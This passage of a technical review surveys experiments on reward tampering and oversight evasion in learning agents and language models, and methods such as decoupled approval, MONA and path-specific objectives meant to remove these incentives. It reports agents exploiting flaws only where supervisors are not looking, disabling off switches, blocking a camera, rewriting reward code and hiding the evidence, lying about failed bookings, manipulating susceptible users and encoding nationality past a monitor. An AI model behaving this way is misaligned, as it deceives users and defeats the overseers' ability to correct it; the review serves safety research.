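Experiments on working agents support some of these predictions and complicate others. Nearly all the experiments use model-free learners in small grids, text games or robot simulators, so they provide much more evidence about how a chance to tamper affects training than about how it affects planning.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

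When an overseer stops an agent or overrides its move, the action that takes place differs from the one the agent chose. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares how four model-free learning algorithms respond to this. The algorithms differ in how they treat the agent's next action.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning, whose updates assume the best next action, learns the policy that would be best if nobody interfered, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. Virtual SARSA updates on the next action the policy would choose, and also ignores interference. Empirical SARSA updates on the action that actually takes place, so it accounts for interference at later steps but not at the current one. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and move towards those that earn the most reward, so they adapt to any interference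 that affects reward.

In one test, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and one time in ten it gets the option it didn't choose. The reward function has a flaw the agent can exploit. In reality, the agent gets a reward of 2 for completing the task and 3 for exploiting the flaw. In the simulation, it gets 0 and 1. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The averages in the last column follow from the rewards.

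| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | $-2.6$ |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

A policy that completed the task everywhere would earn 1.8 on average. Evolution strategies earn more by behaving well only where the supervisor looks. Nobody gave this agent a world model or a planning procedure, and trial and error over whole policies was enough to produce the deception. Q-learning earns the least, but according to Langlois and Everitt it is arguably the better choice for an overseer, because it exposes the flaw in the reward function.

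Ignoring interference has the same drawback here as it did for the TI-ignoring planner, which walked over the diamond tile. In a second grid, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In a third, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but its moves then become unreliable. Q-learning and Virtual SARSA left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical SARSA and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Designers can sometimes get both right by choosing which action to record. If they record the action the agent chose instead of the one that took place, the whisky's effect becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid drinking it.

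The proofs apply to learners that keep a separate estimate for every state and action, which neural networks don't do. Still, the four algorithms learned to treat the supervisor in three different ways, even with the same environment and reward, so knowing that an agent is model-free isn't enough to predict whether it will evade its overseer.

### Screening new experience by present values

A Q-learner that ignores interruptions will still learn to flip the rock weight if flipping it brings more reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adds a check to prevent this. The agent treats each new experience as a proposed change to itself and uses its current values to decide whether to accept it.

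The learner's experience consists of transitions, each of which records a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. The learner stores these and trains on random samples of them. The method also fits a reward model $R_\psi$ to the rewards received so far. Together with the learner's own action values $Q_\theta$, this gives an estimate of what a course of $n$ steps is worth:

$$\hat G_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R_\psi(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n, a_n).$$

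When a new transition arrives, the method works as follows:

1. It compares the reward with the reward model's prediction. If the two nearly agree, it stores the transition and training continues.
2. If they disagree, it makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of steps. One copy trains only on the stored experience. The other also sees the new transition in every batch.
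3. It runs both resulting policies from the usual starting states and scores them with $\hat G_n$, holding $R_\psi$ and $Q_\theta$ at their present values.
4. It stores the transition if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

Opryshko and colleagues tested this on a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which a switch changes the reward for a rock from $-1$ to $+10$. Suppose the agent crosses the switch by accident and pushes in a rock. It receives $+10$ where its reward model predicted $-1$, so the check begins. A copy that trains on the new transition learns to flip the switch and collect rocks, while a copy that doesn't train on it keeps collecting diamonds. The current reward model still scores rocks at $-1$, so the rock-collecting copy scores lower and the agent discards the transition. The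 reward model serves in place of the old weights, which a Q-learner can't query.

The check works only if the two copies have had time to diverge. It failed when Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after a single training step, because behaviour changes only once the new behaviour has the higher estimated value, and by then it also scores higher under the agent's present values. In the grids, they trained the copies for 500 to 7,500 steps, depending on the task, and scored each over 20 runs of 30 steps, or 100 runs in Tomato Watering.

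They also prove a bound. Suppose the estimate is never further than $\varepsilon$ from a policy's true expected return. The method then always rejects a transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$. The factor of two arises because the scores of the two copies can be wrong in opposite directions. If the scoring runs use the true dynamics, then

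$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q,$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and of the value estimates. With the settings for the grids, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$, the right-hand side is about $15.7\,\varepsilon_R + 0.2\,\varepsilon_Q$. If the reward model is off by at most 0.1, on a scale from $-1$ to 1, and the value estimates are exact, $2\varepsilon$ is about 3.1. No policy can earn more than 20, so that margin is fairly wide. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real margin to be narrower because the same errors affect both copies and partly cancel. But the bound covers one transition at a time, so it doesn't limit how much many accepted transitions could cost together.

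They ran seven tasks, four in grids and three with simulated robots, with 10 training runs for each.

| Task | What the designers want | How the agent can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A square at the bottom pays $+5$ |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment square | Crossing costs nothing in the half of episodes with no supervisor |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes | A bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato |
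| Rocks and Diamonds | Deliver diamonds and leave the rocks | A switch makes rocks pay $+10$ |
| Reacher (a robot arm) | Reach a target | Holding still in one small region for 15 steps pays $+50$ |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | Run forwards | Hitting the ground hard at speed triggers a false sensor bonus |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | Run forwards | Keeping its front low at speed triggers a false sensor bonus |

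The base learners were a deep version of Q-learning for the grids and TD3, a related algorithm for continuous movements, for the robots. They exploited the false rewards without the check, but with it they performed about as well on the true task as an "oracle", the same learner trained on the true reward, in all seven tasks. In Box Moving, Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering, they reached that performance faster than the oracle. A policy that stopped learning after the starting phase did much worse on the robot tasks, so the agents hadn't avoided cheating merely by not learning. A common alternative is to penalise a policy for moving away from a trusted one. In Rocks and Diamonds, no strength of that penalty favoured the oracle's policy over both the trusted policy and the cheating one in any of the 10 runs.

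### What the check needs from its designers

These results are good, but they depend on giving the agent starting data with no cheating in it, because otherwise the reward model learns to reward cheating. For the grids, Opryshko and colleagues collected this data in versions without the switch, the bucket or the other means of cheating, so they had to know what to remove. For the robots, random movement was enough, since it rarely triggers the false bonuses. In Box Moving, an agent with no such data did no better than the unprotected learner, while 300 training steps on such data were enough for every run to succeed.

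The check also requires predicting where the two copies' policies lead. By default, the scoring runs used the true environment for this instead of a learned world model. Opryshko and colleagues tried a learned model only in Box Moving, the simplest task, where it worked equally well. The predictions don't have to be fully correct as long as cheating still scores below honest work, but nobody has shown that a learned model is accurate enough for this in the harder tasks.

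The bucket in Tomato Watering corrupts what the agent sees, as the fake diamonds on the lens did. The check rejected the bucket only because the designers supplied a transition model that tracks the real tomatoes. A model that predicted the agent's own view would have forecast a field of watered tomatoes, and the check would not have rejected the bucket. The designers could write a model of the real tomatoes because they had built the world. In a less artificial setting, they would face the pointers problem again.

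An experiment that removed the check is especially relevant to separation. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the honest starting phase and trained the policy on its predictions instead of on the rewards that arrived. This learner has a stored objective but no world model, and it matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks. Most of the protection in those tasks therefore came from fitting an objective to honest experience and then leaving it alone. In Absent Supervisor, though, the frozen model was inaccurate, and 9 of the 10 runs did worse than the worst oracle run. In one Ant run, the policy exploited the frozen model's errors until the predicted return was far above anything it could really earn. (Tomato Watering was the other exception, but the comparison there is unfair because only the agent with the check had the undeceived transition model.)

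The check is thus worth the extra training time when the first reward model is poor, though it too needs that model to be good enough to rank cheating below honest work. In Absent Supervisor, the check became less reliable when ten supervisors were drawn instead of one. The change was purely visual, but the reward model scored the unfamiliar image incorrectly. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent can't remove a rock from the goal area once it is in, so from then on both copies got equal scores when scored from the present state. Opryshko and colleagues therefore had to score them from the start of the episode. On the robot tasks, the checks made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

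The complete method combines a world model, a stored objective and a rule that judges futures by present values, but it uses them to choose training data instead of actions. It also inherits a problem from the TI-considering planner. Suppose the user decides they want rocks after all, and the overseer changes the reward for rocks to $+1$. The copy that trains on this reward will deliver rocks, the present reward model will score them at $-1$, and the agent will discard the correction as if it were tampering. The experiments never changed the true objective, so they didn't test this. An overseer could probably avoid this problem by editing the reward model directly, if the agent allows it.

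### Tampering that hardly pays

In most of those tasks, the unprotected learners cheated because cheating brought more reward. Tampering can also ruin training when it brings almost no reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on an eight-by-eight grid where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent earned reward for reaching the goal and for relieving three "needs" that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Because an agent can't relieve more need than it has, it can earn at most 0.75 in an episode where it never reaches the goal.

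Some agents could take an extra action that reset all their needs to zero. Agents without this action solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs, compared with 2 of 80 for agents that had it. In a second task with a key, a locked door and a ball, adding the action reduced the number of successful runs from 20 of 20 to none.

The reward function didn't favour this outcome. On every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46, about twice what the failing agents earned, by pressing the reset once or twice and then going to the goal. The failing agents hadn't really learned to tamper either. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and when needs grew slowly they pressed the reset on only 6 to 10 per cent of steps, compared with 14 per cent for a random agent. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored performance on the task in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3.

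Metoyer also computed the best plan exactly, on a smaller and simpler grid. When needs grow slowly, that plan presses the reset once at the start and reaches the goal in 12 steps. It gains only 0.012 over the best plan that never presses. A planner with a correct model would therefore tamper a little and still do the task, while PPO failed at the task altogether. The planner and PPO faced different problems, since the exact computation covered the whole grid and left out the need for new views. But the contrast is a reason to be careful about inferring behaviour from incentives, because the incentive to tamper was tiny here and the harm came from how PPO learns.

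Searching for a better reward didn't help. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used an automated search with 1,560 training runs to find rewards of this type that speed up learning. Agents trained with the chosen reward solved the key-and-door task in 20 of 20 runs, but in only 4 of 20 once the reset action was added. Their average success during training fell from 83 to 14 per cent, below the 29 per cent that agents reached with the task reward alone. The search couldn't select against use of the reset action because the action wasn't available during the search.

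### Language models that play the same games

Language models also learn from reward, and they start with far more knowledge than an untrained network. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a well-known set of safety gridworlds, including Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering, into text. The models received an observed reward, while a hidden score measured what the designers wanted.

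Without any training on the games, the models often scored higher on the observed reward than on the hidden score. In Absent Supervisor, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28 on the observed reward and 13 on the hidden score. A high hidden score didn't always mean that a model had understood the game. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open-weight model, scored almost perfectly on a test of whether it would resist interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect. The prompts didn't state the goal of any game, so some low hidden scores reflect wrong guesses about the task. In a boat race, telling another Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from $-9$ to 22, where the maximum is about 45.

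Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. Before training, these models scored poorly on both the observed reward and the hidden score, and this kind of gap between the two appeared only after training. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 on the observed reward and about 25 on the hidden score. In the boat race, the two largest models learned to go back and forth over a single arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Completing laps would have earned an observed reward of up to 50, so their strategy was poor even by the reward they were trained on.

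Finer-grained credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory and a bonus for varied output did not fix this. Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence, which lets the models find a rewarding shortcut at once, so they never try the alternatives. That explanation fits the evidence, though the runs with the largest model on these two games stopped before training had fully settled, and all the trained models are small by present standards.

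### Influencing the people who rate

Two studies from 2024 provided early evidence that language models can learn to tamper or manipulate without being taught the specific behaviour. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes training a model on tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, from echoing a user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the model access to a copy of its own reward code, a situation it had never trained in. It rewrote the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the evidence in 7 of those. A model without this training never tried in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to flatter users reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. The researchers made tampering easy to think of by telling the model it was in training and giving it a private scratchpad.

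Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how a model might tamper by influencing its rater. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and could find new behaviour only through random variation in its answers, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to say that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, and to encourage users to take drugs or steal when they wanted that encouragement.

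Most real users wouldn't reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues also trained a model on a population in which only 2 per cent of users would reward them. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and manipulated them, while giving everyone else sound advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no worse than before training.

The remedies were disappointing. Mixing in safety data improved test scores but did little to reduce the behaviour, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations often helped more, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about completed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead. All the users were simulated, so the result applies to real use only if some real people resemble them.

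Models reliably learned to manipulate raters in the study by Williams and colleagues, but rarely rewrote their reward code in Anthropic's. This fits the idea that chance variation leads an end-to-end policy to flattery much sooner than to the exact sequence of commands needed to rewrite that code. The evidence is weak, however, because Williams and colleagues rewarded manipulation directly, while Anthropic never trained its model on the task where it could edit its reward.

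A later experiment comes closer to testing the causal path. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), models graded their own work. They inflated their grades when the grades determined their reward, and did so less when the reward came from elsewhere. This fits the path criterion, since cutting the path from grade to reward removes the gain from a false grade.

### The comparison nobody seems to have run

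There is less evidence about planners. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of theoretical agents, includes a world in which a reward maximiser earns far more by taking over the reward signal than by following the rules. Model-based robots also exploit learned objectives. In one task in *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a learned scorer was 88 per cent accurate on held-out data, but its ranking of the planner's own proposals correlated with the true reward at only 0.07. Neither result includes a model-free learner with the same opportunity to tamper.

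No published experiment appears to have given a planner and a model-free learner the same tampering option under otherwise equal conditions. The closest is in the original rocks-and-diamonds grid, where Everitt and colleagues compared a standard learner with their model-free current-RF agent. The standard learner collected more reward, but the current-RF agent was much better at delivering diamonds. The two agents used different scoring rules, but neither planned. *AI Risk Demos* suggests comparing a learner with a planner by taking a gridworld in which a deep Q-learner learns a harmful strategy and replacing the learner with a tree search, which could find the strategy without ever trying it.

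Such an experiment would keep the environment, data and reward fixed and vary only the three ingredients of a factored agent. In the grid with the tiles, every agent could learn from the same recordings. In a "tile-only" set, the weights sometimes flip, but no rock reaches the goal area afterwards. A "tile-and-rock" set adds episodes in which a rock does reach the goal area after a flip, and the reward goes up.

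There would be eight agents, one for each combination of three choices. Half would plan with a learned world model, and half would be Q-learners. Half would use the designers' reward formula, and half would use a predictor fitted to the rewards in the recordings, with the objects' positions and the weights as input. Half would score each step with the weights in force at that step, and half with the starting weights. A Q-learner can follow either scoring rule if the engineers rescore the recordings before it trains on them. The arguments so far predict roughly the following.

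| Source of scores | Weights used for scoring | Planner | Q-learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | In force at each step | Tampers after either set | Tampers only after tile-and-rock |
| Fitted predictor | In force at each step | Tampers after tile-and-rock, and after tile-only if the predictor generalises | Tampers only after tile-and-rock |
| Formula | Starting weights | Doesn't tamper | Doesn't tamper |
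| Fitted predictor | Starting weights | Doesn't tamper, if the predictor has learned what the weights do | Doesn't tamper, on the same condition |

If the results matched the table, the protection would come from the scoring rule, and the world model would only let an agent with the wrong rule tamper sooner. A separate world model might still help in layouts that the recordings don't cover, where a planner can work out that flipping the weight leads to a result that scores badly under its starting weights, while a Q-learner has to rely on estimates from other layouts. The experiment should therefore include new layouts. If planners that use the starting weights avoid the tile in those layouts and the matching Q-learners don't, the world model adds protection of its own.

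The failures in earlier experiments suggest some precautions. Metoyer's near-random agents pressed the reset often without preferring it, so each agent should also run in a grid whose tile does nothing. All the agents should be about equally good at delivering diamonds before they are compared. The fitted predictors should be tested on the plans the planners propose, as well as on held-out recordings. Twenty runs without tampering are compatible with a true tampering rate of up to 17 per cent, while a hundred such runs lower that limit to about 4 per cent. For language models, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses sibling models to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, and a similar design could isolate the effect of planning.

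The tile only tests tampering with the reward function. A further experiment should replace it with an overseer who sometimes comes to correct the weights, perhaps in a richer simulation such as REALab, which Kumar and colleagues built to study tampering. The ranking could then change, because a TI-considering planner has a reason to block the overseer, while a Q-learner may allow the correction.

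## Whether the incentive can be removed without separating model and objective

In the experiment proposed above, a Q-learner should be as safe as a planner once engineers rescore its experience with the starting weights. If the rescoring accounts for most of the safety, designers may not need to give the agent a separate world model and objective. They could instead change the training signal so that it no longer rewards influencing the overseer. Decoupled approval and MONA do this for ordinary end-to-end policies. Path-specific objectives and counterfactual planning require someone to supply a causal model.

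### Asking about one action and taking another

An overseer can give approval instead of reward, rating how good each action is, including its long-term consequences. The agent then only has to pick the action with the highest expected rating at each step. It can still gain from tampering, because it receives the rating after acting, and by then the action may have corrupted the rating.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this connection. In the policy-gradient version of their method, each step works as follows:

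1. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy: an action $a$ to take and a query $k$ to ask about.
2. It takes $a$, which may corrupt the feedback channel.
3. The overseer rates $k$, and the agent receives the rating through that channel.
4. Training uses the rating to adjust the probability of $k$, and gives $a$ no credit.

Suppose the agent in the grid is equally likely to push the diamond, which the overseer rates 1, or to step on a tile, which the overseer rates 0. The tile adds 10 to whatever rating arrives in that step. With ordinary approval, the agent receives 1 for the diamond and 10 for the tile, so it learns to visit the tile. With decoupled approval, the agent is on the tile half the time whichever action it asks about. Questions about the diamond average $1 + 5 = 6$, and questions about the tile average $0 + 5 = 5$. The tile adds the same amount to both averages,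 so the difference between them is still correct and the agent learns to push the diamond.

In general, let $\delta(s,k)$ be the overseer's true rating, $c$ the corruption and $\pi$ the policy. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

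The corruption term splits into a product because the corruption depends on $a$ and not on $k$. The product's last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so a bonus that every query shares can't favour any of them. In the causal diagram, this cuts the path from the action that training reinforces, through the corrupted channel, to the rating that reinforces it.

The Q-learning version needs a further correction. When the policy happens to favour the tile, the agent both asks about the tile and steps on it more often. Across training, questions about the tile therefore coincide with inflated ratings, although asking doesn't cause the inflation. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for questions the agent seldom asks. They ran each method 100 times on a two-action problem with the same numbers as in the example. The corrected version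 favoured the right action on more than 80 per cent of steps in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none with ordinary approval. Checking a diagram for paths would have missed this problem, because it comes from a correlation that builds up as the policy changes.

They ran larger tests in REALab, which Kumar and colleagues designed so that the distance between two blocks in the agent's world encodes the rating. Pushing one block corrupts the next rating, and pushing the other corrupts all later ones. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. A network trained on secure rewards served as the overseer, and its ratings did not penalise tampering.

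| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards (for comparison) | 6% | 14.8 |

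The agent with secure rewards gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate probably comes from accidental bumps. The decoupled policy-gradient agent had the same rate. But most of the improvement over standard learning came from short-sighted training on approval, which reduced tampering to 18 per cent without decoupling. Agents trained that way didn't seek out the blocks, but moved them if they lay on the way to the apples. The agent with the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

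Decoupling mattered more in 1,000 small random environments where the corruption was larger than the rewards. The decoupled agent earned at least 80 per cent of its overseer's own return in all of them, while the agent with ordinary approval did so in 35 per cent of them.

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every rating, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. Suppose the tile adds 10 only to ratings of stepping on the tile. If the policy steps on the tile half the time, questions about the tile get an average rating of 5 and questions about the diamond get 1, so training favours the tile. If the policy steps on the tile less than 10 per cent of the time, the diamond gets the higher average rating, so an agent that seldom tampers at first may stay safe.

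Flattery is a harder case for decoupling. An overseer has to read an assistant's reply to rate it, and a flattering reply influences the overseer whether or not the assistant ever sends it. Decoupling does not prevent this, because the corruption comes from the query itself.

### Leaving the long-term judgement to the overseer

MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains on approval in a similarly short-sighted way but without decoupling. At each step the agent picks the action that maximises

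$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards that actually arrive later. A MONA agent can still work towards distant results, but training only teaches it plans whose individual steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

MONA removes the paths from an action through later states to later rewards. In the grid, the agent's reward for stepping on the rock tile is only the overseer's rating of that step, however much reward the rocks would bring later. The agent also has no reason to block an overseer from changing its weights, because the benefit would come later. The path from the action to the present rating remains, so the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well, as *MONA* acknowledges.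 MONA therefore doesn't help with flattery, since an assistant can flatter its rater in a single reply.

The paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Two of them use the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and have two steps each.

In the programming task, the model writes ten tests for a problem, then writes code and is rewarded when the code passes those tests. A second model checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover the problem. Over ten runs, ordinary training produced trivial tests and code that passed them but did poorly on held-out tests. MONA received less measured reward but did better on the held-out tests.

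In the loan task, the model summarises an application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalises references to the applicant's nationality. The "correct" decisions match the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and nationality every time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one $-1$, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The model given ordinary training scored higher than this, with a monitor penalty below 0.002. It had learned to describe an English applicant more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh one, and to decide by the tone of the summary. The model trained with MONA scored roughly 0.4, and its performance didn't change when the researchers altered the applicant's nationality.

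In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a grid four squares wide is supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes. Agents with a long enough planning horizon learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent did the task as intended.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed this contrast in the data released with the original code. Ordinary training led to blocking and double scoring in 91.5 per cent of cases, while MONA never did and led to the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent. Heath also replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, two classifiers that estimate how likely an action is to lead to intended or to cheating behaviour. The best version never cheated but did the task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, against about a million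 in the original, so this agent may not have trained long enough to learn to cheat. The learned overseer also has to be able to recognise cheating, which MONA was meant to make unnecessary.

The approval must be based on foresight rather than results. When the researchers rated each loan summary by having a frozen copy of the model make a decision from it and checking that decision, the cheating returned because the agent learned to signal nationality to the copy. Even a prediction market could bring the cheating back if traders spotted the hidden signal and bet that it would work.

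This rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. *MONA* gives the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA still does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the true value of letting that expert take over after the action. *MONA* advised against using the method on the systems of January 2025, since developers could probably still catch and correct cheating by those systems.

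### Ignoring effects that run through a person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world delicate if its desired state is hard to specify and it is easy to harm deliberately. A user's political views are an example. Few designers would want to write a reward function that ranks them, so the paper's method trains the agent to disregard whatever it achieves by changing them.

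Let $Z$ be the delicate variable and $\bar a$ a default action. The agent scores each action $a$ by

$$\mathcal{U}(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

the utility that would follow if it took $a$ while $Z$ developed as it would have under $\bar a$. This cuts the arrows into $Z$ from the agent's actions and from the rest of the state those actions affect, so the agent can't gain by controlling $Z$.

The method can also remove the incentive for the planner that shut the door so its overseer wouldn't see it cross fresh paint. Suppose designers treat what the overseer sees as the delicate variable and standing still as the default. The agent then scores every plan as if the overseer had watched it stand still. The direct route scores 8 and shutting the door first scores 7, so the agent crosses the paint in full view and the overseer can step in.

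In a small test, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes the person in. An agent that plans as if the person will stay put takes the long path. If a random slip sends the person into the river anyway, that agent then uses the short path, so it responds to changes in the delicate variable (the person's position) without trying to cause them.

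The score combines two histories that never occur together, one in which the agent took $a$ and one in which it took $\bar a$. Designers can't measure this combination experimentally beyond a single step, so they need a simulator or a causal model with further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in $Z$: simulate it under a trusted policy, apply a rule for how it usually develops, or freeze it at its current value. Current-RF optimisation freezes the reward function and counterfactual reward functions simulate a trusted policy, while decoupled approval uses a second draw from the agent's own policy. Freezing a person's preferences can lock them in, as happened with Bob's conspiracy theories.

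### Planning in an altered world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) puts the edited model inside the agent. The agent learns a world model in the usual way. Its designers specify which arrows in that model to delete or reroute, producing a "planning world" that deliberately differs from the real one. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real world.

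One of Holtman's agents makes paperclips and has a terminal through which people can send it a new reward function. The agent can make 10 paperclips or type in a reward function that always returns $10^{10000}$. If it plans with an accurate world model, it chooses the huge reward, and would fight people for the terminal even with a 1 per cent chance of winning. If it plans with the edited model, it makes paperclips, because in that model the terminal's current signal determines all future rewards, and later signals affect neither the rewards nor the agent's actions. This is in effect the TI-ignoring current-RF planner, described as a change to the world model instead of as a scoring rule.

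Holtman treats a stop button the same way. People in the planning world can press it, but the agent there keeps running when they do, so it gains no direct benefit from guarding the button.

The edits remove only the paths that designers have thought of. The terminal's signal no longer matters to the agent, but the terminal is made of metal, which the agent could turn into paperclips. Holtman suggests keeping the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby. The agent might also plan to threaten people into making paperclips, and block the stop button first to make the threat more effective. The planning world also contains simulated people, who react to the edits. In some of Holtman's earlier simulations, they attacked the agent because their terminal didn't work, and this had odd effects on the agent's behaviour in the real world.

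All of Holtman's designs use a world model. In principle, designers could reward a model-free agent for acting as the counterfactual planner would, but Holtman warns that training might take impractically long. The stop button is much easier to adapt to model-free agents, which fits Langlois and Everitt's result that Q-learning ignores interruptions even when nothing has been edited.

### Where the predictions come from

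| Method | Path it cuts | Source of long-term predictions | World model in the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | From an action through corrupted feedback to the rating of that action | The overseer | Not needed |
| MONA | From an action through later states to later rewards | The overseer | Not needed |
| Path-specific objectives | From an action through the delicate variable to the score | A simulator or causal model | Not needed after training |
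| Counterfactual planning | Whichever paths the designers delete | The agent's edited world model | Needed |

An agent can lose some of its incentives to tamper without a separate world model and objective. The policies in REALab had neither, and they tampered far less once the training signal changed. But someone still has to predict the consequences of actions. When the agent is trained on approval, the overseer both predicts and judges them, so the separation has in a sense moved outside the agent.

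Training an agent on approval is awkward if the worry is influence over the overseer, because the agent depends on the overseer's judgement at every step. A current-RF planner with a written reward formula can choose its actions without consulting anyone. Approval methods therefore do little to prevent persuasion, though they deal well with slow schemes and corrupted channels. Path-specific objectives could remove the reward for persuasion too, but designers would need a model of how the overseer's beliefs respond to the agent's actions, and few people could build one for a real overseer.

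The experiments tested the approval methods under favorable conditions. The overseer in REALab was a network already trained on the task with true rewards, and the one in Camera Dropbox had access to the value of every move. A human overseer would also have to rate actions that nobody takes, without seeing their results.

### Influence as a side effect

An agent with no incentive to influence someone may still influence them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome meets the path criterion for an incentive. Removing that path makes any remaining influence unintended, but the influence can be just as large as before.

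Suppose a user clicks on 50 per cent of gardening posts and 60 per cent of scandal posts, and grows fonder of whatever they see. A recommender scored by the user's original tastes will always show scandal posts, because they had the higher click rate. A few months later, the user clicks on 90 per cent of scandal posts. This change did not raise the recommender's score, but a system that aimed to cause it would have shown the same posts.

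Farquhar and colleagues found a milder version of this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Over 100 runs, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences, while accuracy stayed similar and training took less than 15 per cent longer. But the drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommendations made it faster because an accurate system keeps showing people the same topics.

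Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it much. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives use as a mallet. The hardware that stores a reward function may be stable. Political views may be too, since they already withstand much deliberate persuasion, but that may not hold if the posts a person finds most interesting would also radicalise them.

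One harmful example is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a variable is stable. If designers penalised the agent for any change in the variable, the agent would again have a reason to control it, this time to stop users from changing their own minds.
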